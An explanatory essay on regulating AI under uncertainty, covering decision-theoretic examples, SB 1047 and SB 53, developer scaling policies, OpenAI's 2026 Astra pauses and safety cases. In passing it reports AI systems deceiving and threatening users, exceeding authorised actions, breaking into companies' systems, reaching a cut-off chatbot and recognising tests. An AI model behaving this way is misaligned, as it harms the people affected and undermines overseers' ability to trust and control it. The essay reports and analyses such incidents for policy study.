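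| Wait for the research, with a fifth of the danger in the meantime | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Waiting saves 0.25 if nothing can go wrong before the results arrive, because the government avoids paying for a rule it doesn't need. This saving, called the option value of delay, disappears once a tenth of the danger falls within the waiting period. Waiting is also pointless if the research can't change the decision. If it could only narrow the range to between 3% and 10%, the rule would be worth making whatever the researchers found.

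These figures assume that the government pays the whole cost at once and can't recover it. Suppose instead that the cost builds up steadily, officials can repeal the rule, and a fifth of the danger comes before the results arrive. Making the rule now and repealing it if the probability turns out to be 1% then gives an average loss of 3.55, compared with 3.9 for waiting. Bommasani's group is therefore right to ask for stronger evidence when a rule is hard to reverse. The same reasoning favours acting early with rules that are easy to repeal. Companies that profit from a rule may fight to keep it, so an expiry date in the law would help.

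Officials may be as unsure about the rule's effect as about the danger. If the rule removes only a tenth of the danger instead of half, the probability has to exceed 10% before the rule is worth its cost, and nobody in the example puts it that high. If the rule makes the danger worse, no probability can justify it. A critic can therefore accept that AI could be catastrophic and still oppose a particular law.

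### Whether probabilities of catastrophe are usable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't use estimates of the probability of extinction at all. In the 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they call such figures pseudo-quantification, meaning speculation that gains authority from being expressed as a number. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but argue that governments have to set priorities, as they already do when they give little attention to the possibility of an alien invasion.

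Their strongest argument is that nobody can check these forecasts against a record of past cases. They also hold that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a restriction.

Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that requiring precise odds before regulating would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without such odds. Tokson also says experts have some basis for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. They can break it into steps, such as people building AI more capable than themselves, failing to give it the right goals, and losing out to it. Each step has precedents, including AI systems that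 have pursued the wrong goal and species that humans have driven extinct. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates.

The precedents make an estimate possible but not necessarily reliable. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of the three steps has a probability between 20% and 60%, given that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.8%, and multiplying the high ones gives 21.6%. That range is too wide to show whether the probability is above the 2% needed in the example, so Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say the estimate doesn't settle the matter.

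But a government that refuses to use a number still has to decide whether to act. If it rejects the rule in the example, it acts as if the probability, or its confidence in the rule, were too low to justify the cost. If forecasts are too unreliable to show that a restriction would reduce the danger, they are also too unreliable to show that it wouldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense over a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, such as better defences against hackers. This is sensible, but it leaves out measures that are worthwhile only if the danger is real, such as slowing down AI development.

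Tokson favours a maximin approach, choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Taken literally, this would reject the rule in the example. The rule only halves the chance of the harm, so in the worst case the harm still happens and the government loses 101 units instead of 100. Maximin supports the rule only if officials apply it to the estimates. They would assume that the highest estimate is right and compare an average loss of 10 without the rule to 6 with it. This gives all the weight to the most pessimistic expert, so a single alarming estimate could justify almost any rule.

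### The half-seen die

One way to resolve this dispute is to stop asking experts for a single number. As an illustration, Lohn (2026) asks in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* how sure you should be that the next roll of a six-sided die will show a star when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

You know that one side has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the extent of 1/6, or 17%. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this Belief. You know that two sides are blank, but the other four could all have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%. In general:

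Belief = strength of the evidence for an outcome

Plausibility = 1 − strength of the evidence against it

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is your ignorance, which is 50% here because you haven't seen half of the sides. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars. That assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If you instead assumed that each hidden side is equally likely to have a star or be blank, you would say 5/12, or about 42%. A listener couldn't tell from either number how much of the die you have seen.

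An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% could have complete evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and three-quarters against. Belief and Plausibility would then both be 25%. Or she could have almost no evidence, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn shows that both cases give the same probability, because he calculates it only from the evidence for and against and leaves out how much is unknown.

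In the example of the rule that is worth adopting when the probability is above 2%, an official who takes the 25% at face value would act in both cases. But research, and a rule that is easy to repeal, are worth much more in the second case, because almost everything remains to be learned there and nothing more can be learned in the first.

The distinction matters even more when officials combine the views of several experts. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If they don't know whether the remaining 85% and 80% should count for or against a catastrophe, their combined Belief that it will happen is 32%, because each adds some evidence for it and neither has any against it. If they are instead 85% and 80% confident that it won't happen, their combined Belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on the method. An official who had asked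 only "How confident are you?" couldn't tell which result was right. Lohn therefore recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

These questions would improve an official's understanding of a dispute, but they won't settle whether to act. Someone who knows nothing about a danger, whether from AI or an alien invasion, gives it a Belief of zero and a Plausibility of 100%. Lohn thinks high Plausibility might motivate more aggressive policy, but a government could use that reasoning to justify a rule against anything it had never studied. He also admits that the methods for combining experts' judgments can give strange results, and that experts may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have had less practice using them.

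### Biased evidence

A government that waits for better evidence also has to consider where that evidence will come from. Casper and colleagues argue that existing research is biased, and that a policy based only on that research will therefore systematically neglect some dangers.

Some of the bias comes from what companies choose to publish. After Microsoft released its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, users found that it sometimes deceived and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies may also avoid writing about dangers internally. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning businesses that if an engineer describes a possible design fault in an email, an opposing lawyer could later show the email to a jury.

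Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can easily check whether a model insults a group of people, but subtler prejudices in its answers are harder to detect, and effects on a whole society are harder still. An unprecedented danger leaves no record to measure. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Those nine flights were weak evidence of safety, because a craft with a 7% chance of disaster on each flight would have about an even chance of completing nine safely.

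Industry money is another possible source of bias. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 call for evidence-based policy had company ties they hadn't disclosed in it. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had founded AI companies. The group behind the call later added a general note about unlisted affiliations, and named several members' ties when it published a fuller proposal in 2025.

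The evidence can overstate the danger of AI as well as understate it. A company has a reason to hide faults in its product, so selective publication probably makes AI look safer than it is. But safety researchers get attention and funding for alarming results, and some benefits of AI are also hard to measure. An official who knows only that the evidence is biased can't tell which way to correct it. The best remedy is evidence from people who don't gain from either answer, but they usually need access that only the company can give.

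### Manufactured doubt

Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies have exploited demands for evidence. Casper and colleagues describe a common strategy in which companies fund research that casts doubt on a danger, then say there isn't enough evidence to act. S. J. Green, who had been head of research at British American Tobacco and had helped it do this, later broke with the company and said that a demand for scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay".

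Casper and colleagues present three unlabelled statements and ask readers to guess the subject of each, to show how similar the arguments sound. The statements come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI. All three say that the evidence doesn't yet justify the proposed measures.

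The resemblance is a good reason to ask who is speaking and what they know, but it doesn't show that the speaker is wrong. People also say "the evidence doesn't justify this" when it is true. Those who asked for more evidence before a ban on the sweetener saccharin, for example, were right. Studies in the 1970s found that saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and American regulators proposed a ban. Congress blocked it and required a warning label instead. Researchers later found that saccharin caused the cancer through a process that doesn't apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

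The tobacco comparison also fails in other ways. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to deaths that had already happened, and the US Surgeon General had concluded the year before that it caused lung cancer in men. The companies were creating doubt about something that independent scientists largely agreed on. There are no comparable deaths or scientific agreement in the case of an AI catastrophe. Much of the doubt is real, and people who don't sell AI models, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, share it. Fossil-fuel companies forecast severe harm in internal reports while publicly playing it down. Nobody has shown that an AI company is hiding a similar forecast of catastrophe.

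Unlike tobacco executives, the heads of some AI companies have warned about their own products. Their warnings could still be self-interested, since strict rules might burden smaller rivals more. Because an AI company may profit from exaggerating a danger as well as from denying it, officials can't work out the truth simply by assuming the opposite of what the industry says.

The comparison with tobacco companies, which asked for more proof of a documented harm, works better for harms that AI is already causing than for future ones. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at Stanford, said there hadn't been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI, although researchers have repeatedly found that language models associate different groups of people with different qualities.

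### Rules that restrict and rules that inform

Casper and colleagues think the dispute becomes easier once people separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

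Casper and colleagues list 15 aims for AI regulation. Governments could make developers register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, report serious incidents, and document how they would shut a system down. Governments could also protect employees who report violations. None of this requires officials to decide beforehand which danger is the most serious. By Casper and colleagues' count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the aims, South Korea three, and the United States and Britain one each.

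In the earlier example, if the probability of harm is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, a reporting rule that quickly revealed which would provide information worth 0.25 units. The reporting rule would be worth having if it cost less than that, even if it prevented no harm by itself. If the higher figure has only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the government wouldn't make the restrictive rule without more information. Learning the truth would then be worth 0.4 units, because one time in ten it would save the government from a mistake with a loss of 4 units.

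Uncertainty therefore affects the case for restrictions and the case for reporting rules differently. A restriction is justified if the average estimate is high enough, however uncertain it is, while a reporting rule is justified if the reports might change what the government does. When every honest estimate is far above or far below the level that justifies a restriction, reports are of little use in deciding whether to impose one, though they may still help officials enforce the law or discover a danger nobody had considered.

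Critics of process rules say that the paperwork would burden developers and lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to meet the most demanding requirements, and that stricter rules would follow only if lawmakers found the evidence persuasive. This reply is strong for large companies, but small ones may not have made such promises, which is a reason to exempt them. The reply also depends on lawmakers interpreting the evidence well. A long safety report can reassure an official who doesn't notice that the developer tested only what it expected to pass. Rivals can also learn from published test scores that they are close behind, which, in models of races between developers, can make everyone take more risks.

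Some rules don't fit neatly into either category. A requirement to test a model before release is a process rule if the developer may release it whatever the result, but a restriction if a bad result stops the release. Testing delays the product in either case, so officials who call the requirement "mere transparency" would be understating its burden.

### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's SB 1047 combined both kinds of rules. The bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, report incidents, and be able to shut down models under their control. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage through certain kinds of attack or accident. Tokson supported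 the bill as a small step in the right direction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged him to do so. In a letter quoted by Casper and colleagues, they wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. In terms of the worked example, they were arguing that the probability is too low.

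Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, regardless of how people used them. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the public could have a false sense of security. This is an argument that the rule would remove too little of the danger. If a rule halves the danger from the models it covers, but those models account for only half of the total, it removes a quarter of the danger, and the probability has to exceed 4% instead of 2%. Newsom said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", but he also agreed with the bill's supporters that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so his veto wasn't a general endorsement of waiting.

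Casper and colleagues accept that cost and computing power are poor measures of danger, and that a restriction based on them needs careful study. But they think these measures are good enough for a process rule, because at worst a harmless company has to fill in some forms. Newsom's criticism therefore applies more to the ban on risky releases than to the reporting requirements.

California's next steps fit this distinction. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn of such risks and forbids developers from making materially false statements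 about those risks. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require outside audits or a means of shutting models down, or ban the release of a dangerous model.

Other governments have acted since the veto. South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, a year later. Lawmakers who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could still agree that they wanted to know more. Political convenience may explain this agreement as well as any theory of evidence does, since companies find it easier to accept a reporting rule than a ban.

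SB 53 still lets developers choose how to assess their own models, so the state may learn little about a danger they didn't look for. Without auditors, the state also has few ways to check what developers write, apart from employees who are willing to come forward.

A government also needs the legal power to respond to the reports and people who can understand them. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that it should build this capacity now and avoid heavy regulation in the meantime. Besides reporting rules and whistleblower protection, they want more government testing of models, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new law. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost. Their case depends on capable institutions taking a long time to build, because a government that could hire and train a competent regulator in a month could wait until the danger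 was clear.

The main attraction of this plan is that people who think AI will probably be beneficial and people who think it will probably be disastrous can both accept it. Winter and Bullock admit that the two groups may disagree about what to do with the capacity once it exists. The plan also works only if clear evidence arrives before the worst harm does, and if officials then use their powers. Someone who expects the first unmistakable evidence to be the catastrophe itself has a reason to want restrictions sooner. A government can reduce the risk that officials won't act by deciding in advance which test result or incident would trigger a restriction, so that companies can't start a new argument about the burden of proof after the evidence arrives.

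## How AI developers act when a danger cannot be ruled out

Several AI companies have promised to decide in advance which test results would make them change their plans. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for adding safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares 12 such policies. Most rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

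### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, and OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented route to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

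OpenAI starts with automated tests and chooses beforehand which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study. It then recommends a course of action to the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people may later find ways to get better performance from it.

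Tests therefore leave a range of possible abilities, and a developer needs a rule for the cases where the range includes the threshold. It can act only when the evidence shows that the model is dangerous, or it can act unless the evidence rules the danger out. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model's ability, according to the tests | Act when the danger is shown | Act unless it is ruled out |
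|---|---|---|
| 20–40 | No new safeguards | No new safeguards |
| 50–70 | No new safeguards | New safeguards |
| 30–90 | No new safeguards | New safeguards |
| 65–80 | New safeguards | New safeguards |

Better tests might narrow the range from 30–90 to 35–55. A developer that adds extra safeguards unless danger is ruled out could then drop them, so it has a reason to pay for those tests. If it added safeguards only when danger was shown, it would have nothing to gain from the tests, because the results could only leave its obligations unchanged or increase them.

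Both rules need a standard of proof, because nobody can rule out a danger with total certainty. A developer has to decide how small the chance that the model is above the threshold must be to ignore it, such as 5% or 1%. OpenAI's framework leaves this to "holistic judgment", which lets the committee be cautious or lenient.

### Safeguards for models that might not need them

Anthropic explained in May 2025 that its policy then required it to add safeguards to a model unless it had determined that the model was far enough below a danger threshold. It had determined this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

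Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold that requires them. The protections included programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

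In this case, uncertainty clearly made Anthropic more cautious, but caution was also fairly easy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had begun preparing the safeguards because it expected a model to need them soon. The company could release the model on time, and the checks added only moderately to the cost of running it.

OpenAI twice applied its High rating as a precaution. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biological danger, though it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking. A High rating requires safeguards but doesn't forbid release, and OpenAI released both products.

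These three cases show that companies will accept some expense because of a danger they haven't confirmed, but not whether they would give up a product for the same reason.

### Astra and the pauses of 2026

The Critical level was a harder test, because OpenAI's framework told it to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, described what it had slowed or stopped:

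- It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- Its largest planned run of such training was still on hold.
- A significant number of research tasks involving Astra were paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI said these measures had caused great cost and delay. It also expanded its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

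OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the attack on Hugging Face in July and the evidence about Astra. It stopped many research tasks immediately after the attack, before it reached its conclusion about Astra, so the attack was enough to cause some of the pauses. It began to monitor all use of Astra with tools only after 7 August, so that measure was a response to the danger it couldn't rule out. Either reason could explain the two-week pause.

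OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, and some training continued under the new security rules. Whether that broke its own policy depends on how one reads "halt further development". In 2025 OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in August 2026 it was still promising that update. In its defence, OpenAI had found only that Astra might be Critical, and a rule written for models that have reached a threshold is hard to apply to one that may have. OpenAI was also already defining stricter safeguards.

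OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and resolved the doubt on 1 September by classifying Astra as Critical for hacking. Two days later it began releasing the model, but only a small group of testers could use its full hacking abilities. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, mentions another new step, a mandatory test of Astra's alignment before more of OpenAI's staff could use it. A Critical rating had delayed OpenAI's work and added conditions to the release without preventing it.

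OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent reached an outside chatbot that it was supposed to be cut off from. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. Because tests had found a fault, the cancellation didn't need a precautionary rule. Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. The cancellation served both safety and OpenAI's commercial interest, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would sacrifice for safety than the August delays.

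The incidents also showed that a developer can comply with thresholds that mainly restrict public releases and still cause harm while testing a model to find out which rules apply. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing at which Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy institute, said companies often run their newest models internally without the safeguards they use in public. He added that published tests may not reflect how the models are used. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's models were running without their usual monitoring when they broke into three companies' systems.

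### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026, after OpenAI's two High ratings and before its first pause, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

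Anthropic (2026) had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and it gave ambiguous tests as one reason this had not gone as planned. Its models were in a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it added safeguards in these doubtful cases, but that its uncertainty gave it a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

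Another reason was that one company might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone. In a report that Anthropic cited, RAND said that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Government action had meanwhile been slow, and politicians were giving more priority to competitiveness. Anthropic could have made the next level's requirements easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

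Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is based mainly on the argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards continued. The least careful developers would then set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Continuing can be safer than pausing for a careful AI developer, but that depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose the careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of catastrophe and two careless ones add 3 points each, for a total of about 7. If the careful developer stops and its rivals don't change, the total falls to 6. If its staff and customers move to the other two and each of them then adds 3.6 points, the total rises to 7.2, which is worse than if it had continued. If each adds 3.4 points instead, the total is 6.8, and the pause has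 still reduced the risk. A company that doesn't know which of these figures is closer to the truth can't be sure that continuing is safer.

Critics can also point out that every developer could use this argument. If each believes it is more careful than its rivals, none will pause, even though at least some of them must be wrong. A pledge to pause was supposed to hold when stopping was expensive, but that is when a company has the strongest motive to conclude that stopping would be a mistake.

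Some had already accused Anthropic of changing its promises when it was time to keep them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out in May 2025 that the company had promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at the third level without publishing that definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

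Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Changing the policy openly is also better than leaving in place a promise the company expects to break. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a commitment to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Some stricter commitments would apply only when it was confident that other developers were meeting them too.

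Outsiders will learn more from these reports than they would from an unused pledge, but a report doesn't stop anything. The change matters most when Anthropic can't rule out a danger and can't provide the safeguards for it. The old policy required a pause in that case, while the new one leaves the company to judge whether a pause would do more harm than good.

Anthropic was also precautionary about its rivals. It feared that one developer would pause while careless ones carried on, and wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI set itself a stricter test. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after it rigorously confirms that the risks have changed. OpenAI must also say publicly that it is relaxing them, judge that this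 doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

### Why doubt had opposite effects

Anthropic was unsure about biological danger both when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and when it gave up the pledge in February 2026. In the first case it had suitable safeguards ready and the burden of using them was reasonable, while in the second it was considering future safeguards that no company could provide alone. How difficult it was to act probably explains the different decisions better than how unsure the company was.

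But OpenAI accepted expensive delays in August, after its own agents had attacked another company and made the danger much harder to dismiss as speculative. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI still worried about competition, complaining that it had paused to its competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. A handful of decisions by two companies can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that an incident can make a company act on doubts it would otherwise set aside under commercial pressure.

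A company can also choose caution without a pledge. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed the start of training on new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Such a delay gives less assurance than a rule would that the company will pause again, because rivals and governments can't predict a choice it hasn't committed to.

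### Safety cases

Anthropic's new policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, instead of prescribing every safeguard in advance. Engineers in other industries use a standard form for such arguments, called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers could use one to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

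A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. When reviewers must approve it before work continues, work stops if the argument is missing or unconvincing, even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous. This is a more detailed version of taking precautions unless the danger has been ruled out.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) say in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that a developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a given harm, that it is able but under control, or that it is able but trustworthy. They examine a case of the first kind, whose main claim is that releasing a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. This rests on the narrower claims that the model wouldn't make attackers using conventional methods more capable, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Each of these rests on further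 claims and ultimately on evidence such as test results.

Someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know how far to trust the argument. Barrett and colleagues compare this to trusting a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sun have come true 19 times out of 20, a listener can be 95% confident in the next one. An AI developer has no comparable record for a new kind of model, so it has to estimate its confidence in each step of the argument and combine the estimates.

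### Five steps at 95%

Suppose a developer's argument that its model can't help hackers has five steps:

1. The tests cover the tasks that matter.
2. The model did its best on them.
3. The testers scored the results correctly.
4. Tools that people build later won't make the model much more capable.
5. The model on sale will be the one that was tested.

The developer is 95% sure of each step, and the argument needs all five. If the steps are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, it can multiply:

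confidence in the whole = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77

The developer is nearly certain of each step in its safety argument, but has almost a one-in-four chance of being wrong about at least one. Any such error means the argument fails to support its conclusion. The chance of disaster is lower, because a model may be harmless even if the argument for its safety is faulty.

Barrett and colleagues applied this method to a small part of their case, with seven components. To be 95% confident in all seven together, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each. They also tried the simpler method of adding up the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, so the answer is nearly the same. For the five steps above, the doubts add up to 25%, which leaves a confidence of 75%.

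The assumption of independence can make the result too high or too low:

| How failures in the five steps are related | Confidence in the whole |
|---|---|
| No two steps ever fail together | 75% |
| The steps are independent | 77% |
| All five fail together or not at all | 95% |

Adding the doubts is the cautious method because it gives the lowest confidence that five steps at 95% can produce, however the steps are related. If all the steps depend on one assumption, such as that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test, the overall confidence could be close to 95%. A critic who multiplies the probabilities without checking for dependence may make a good argument look weaker than it is.

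Dependence instead lowers a developer's confidence when it uses several arguments as backups for one another. Suppose the developer has one argument that the model can't help hackers and another that the safeguards would stop it from doing so, and is 77% confident in each. If the arguments are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that at least one is sound. If both rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that confidence falls to about 88%, and adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption cannot raise it above 90%.

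Barrett and colleagues likewise suggest that several different arguments for one claim might support it better than a single chain. Their 99.3% comes from a chain of independent claims that must all hold, so it isn't a requirement for every safety case. They think such confidence would be very hard to reach for a step that depends on a guess about the future, and harder still for a complete case. Overprecision is common, and few people have shown the accuracy that an engineer claims by writing down 99.3%.

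Developers can make such estimates more consistent by having language models play a panel of experts. Barrett and colleagues tried this and found that other people could reproduce and inspect the process more easily than an engineer's private judgement. But models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes, so their estimates can be consistent but wrong.

The search for doubts may be the more dependable benefit. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders look for flaws in a developer's safety case, and that the developer first address the doubts that would most reduce its confidence and take the least work to resolve. A developer can also make a weaker claim that it can support better, such as that the chance of an attack causing more than a stated amount of damage is below 1%, instead of claiming that there is no risk.

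### Safety cases before training continues

Most of these ideas concern a model that is ready for release. On 28 September 2026, eight days after the incident that led to its second pause, OpenAI proposed applying them earlier, during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

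According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover containment of the model, monitoring, and training that discourages misbehaviour. Developers would track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set a rate at which training must stop. They would keep records that nobody can alter. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a developer would need separate arguments for using or releasing the finished model.

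IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that under the proposal, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the training run. Managers responsible for training would be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a top-priority alert in time.

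If each reviewer has a veto, one person's doubt is enough to stop a run. But the reviewers all work for the same company and read the same documents, so they may overlook the same flaw. Mowshowitz thought that full implementation would greatly improve on developers' current practice, but he wasn't sure it would be enough. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a standards body by early 2027, which could supply reviewers who have fewer ties to the company that wants to continue the run.

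By 18 November OpenAI had put part of the proposal into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and from there to the public. It trained its most advanced models without live internet access because it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The company acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases. Its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board could examine the decisions, so the people who judged the cases were still mostly insiders.

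InfoCom reported on 1 December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before a model passed a limit, its developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Society could raise the limits as safety methods improved. To pass the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

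For measuring progress towards a limit, OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity comes from the same penalty that developers use to train a model to predict text:

perplexity = e^(average penalty per token)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.25 has an average penalty of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is more precise than a committee's judgement of whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, but it is much less closely related to danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that laboratories can't easily compare their figures, and that perplexity doesn't measure the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

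## How to test a claim to understand an AI system

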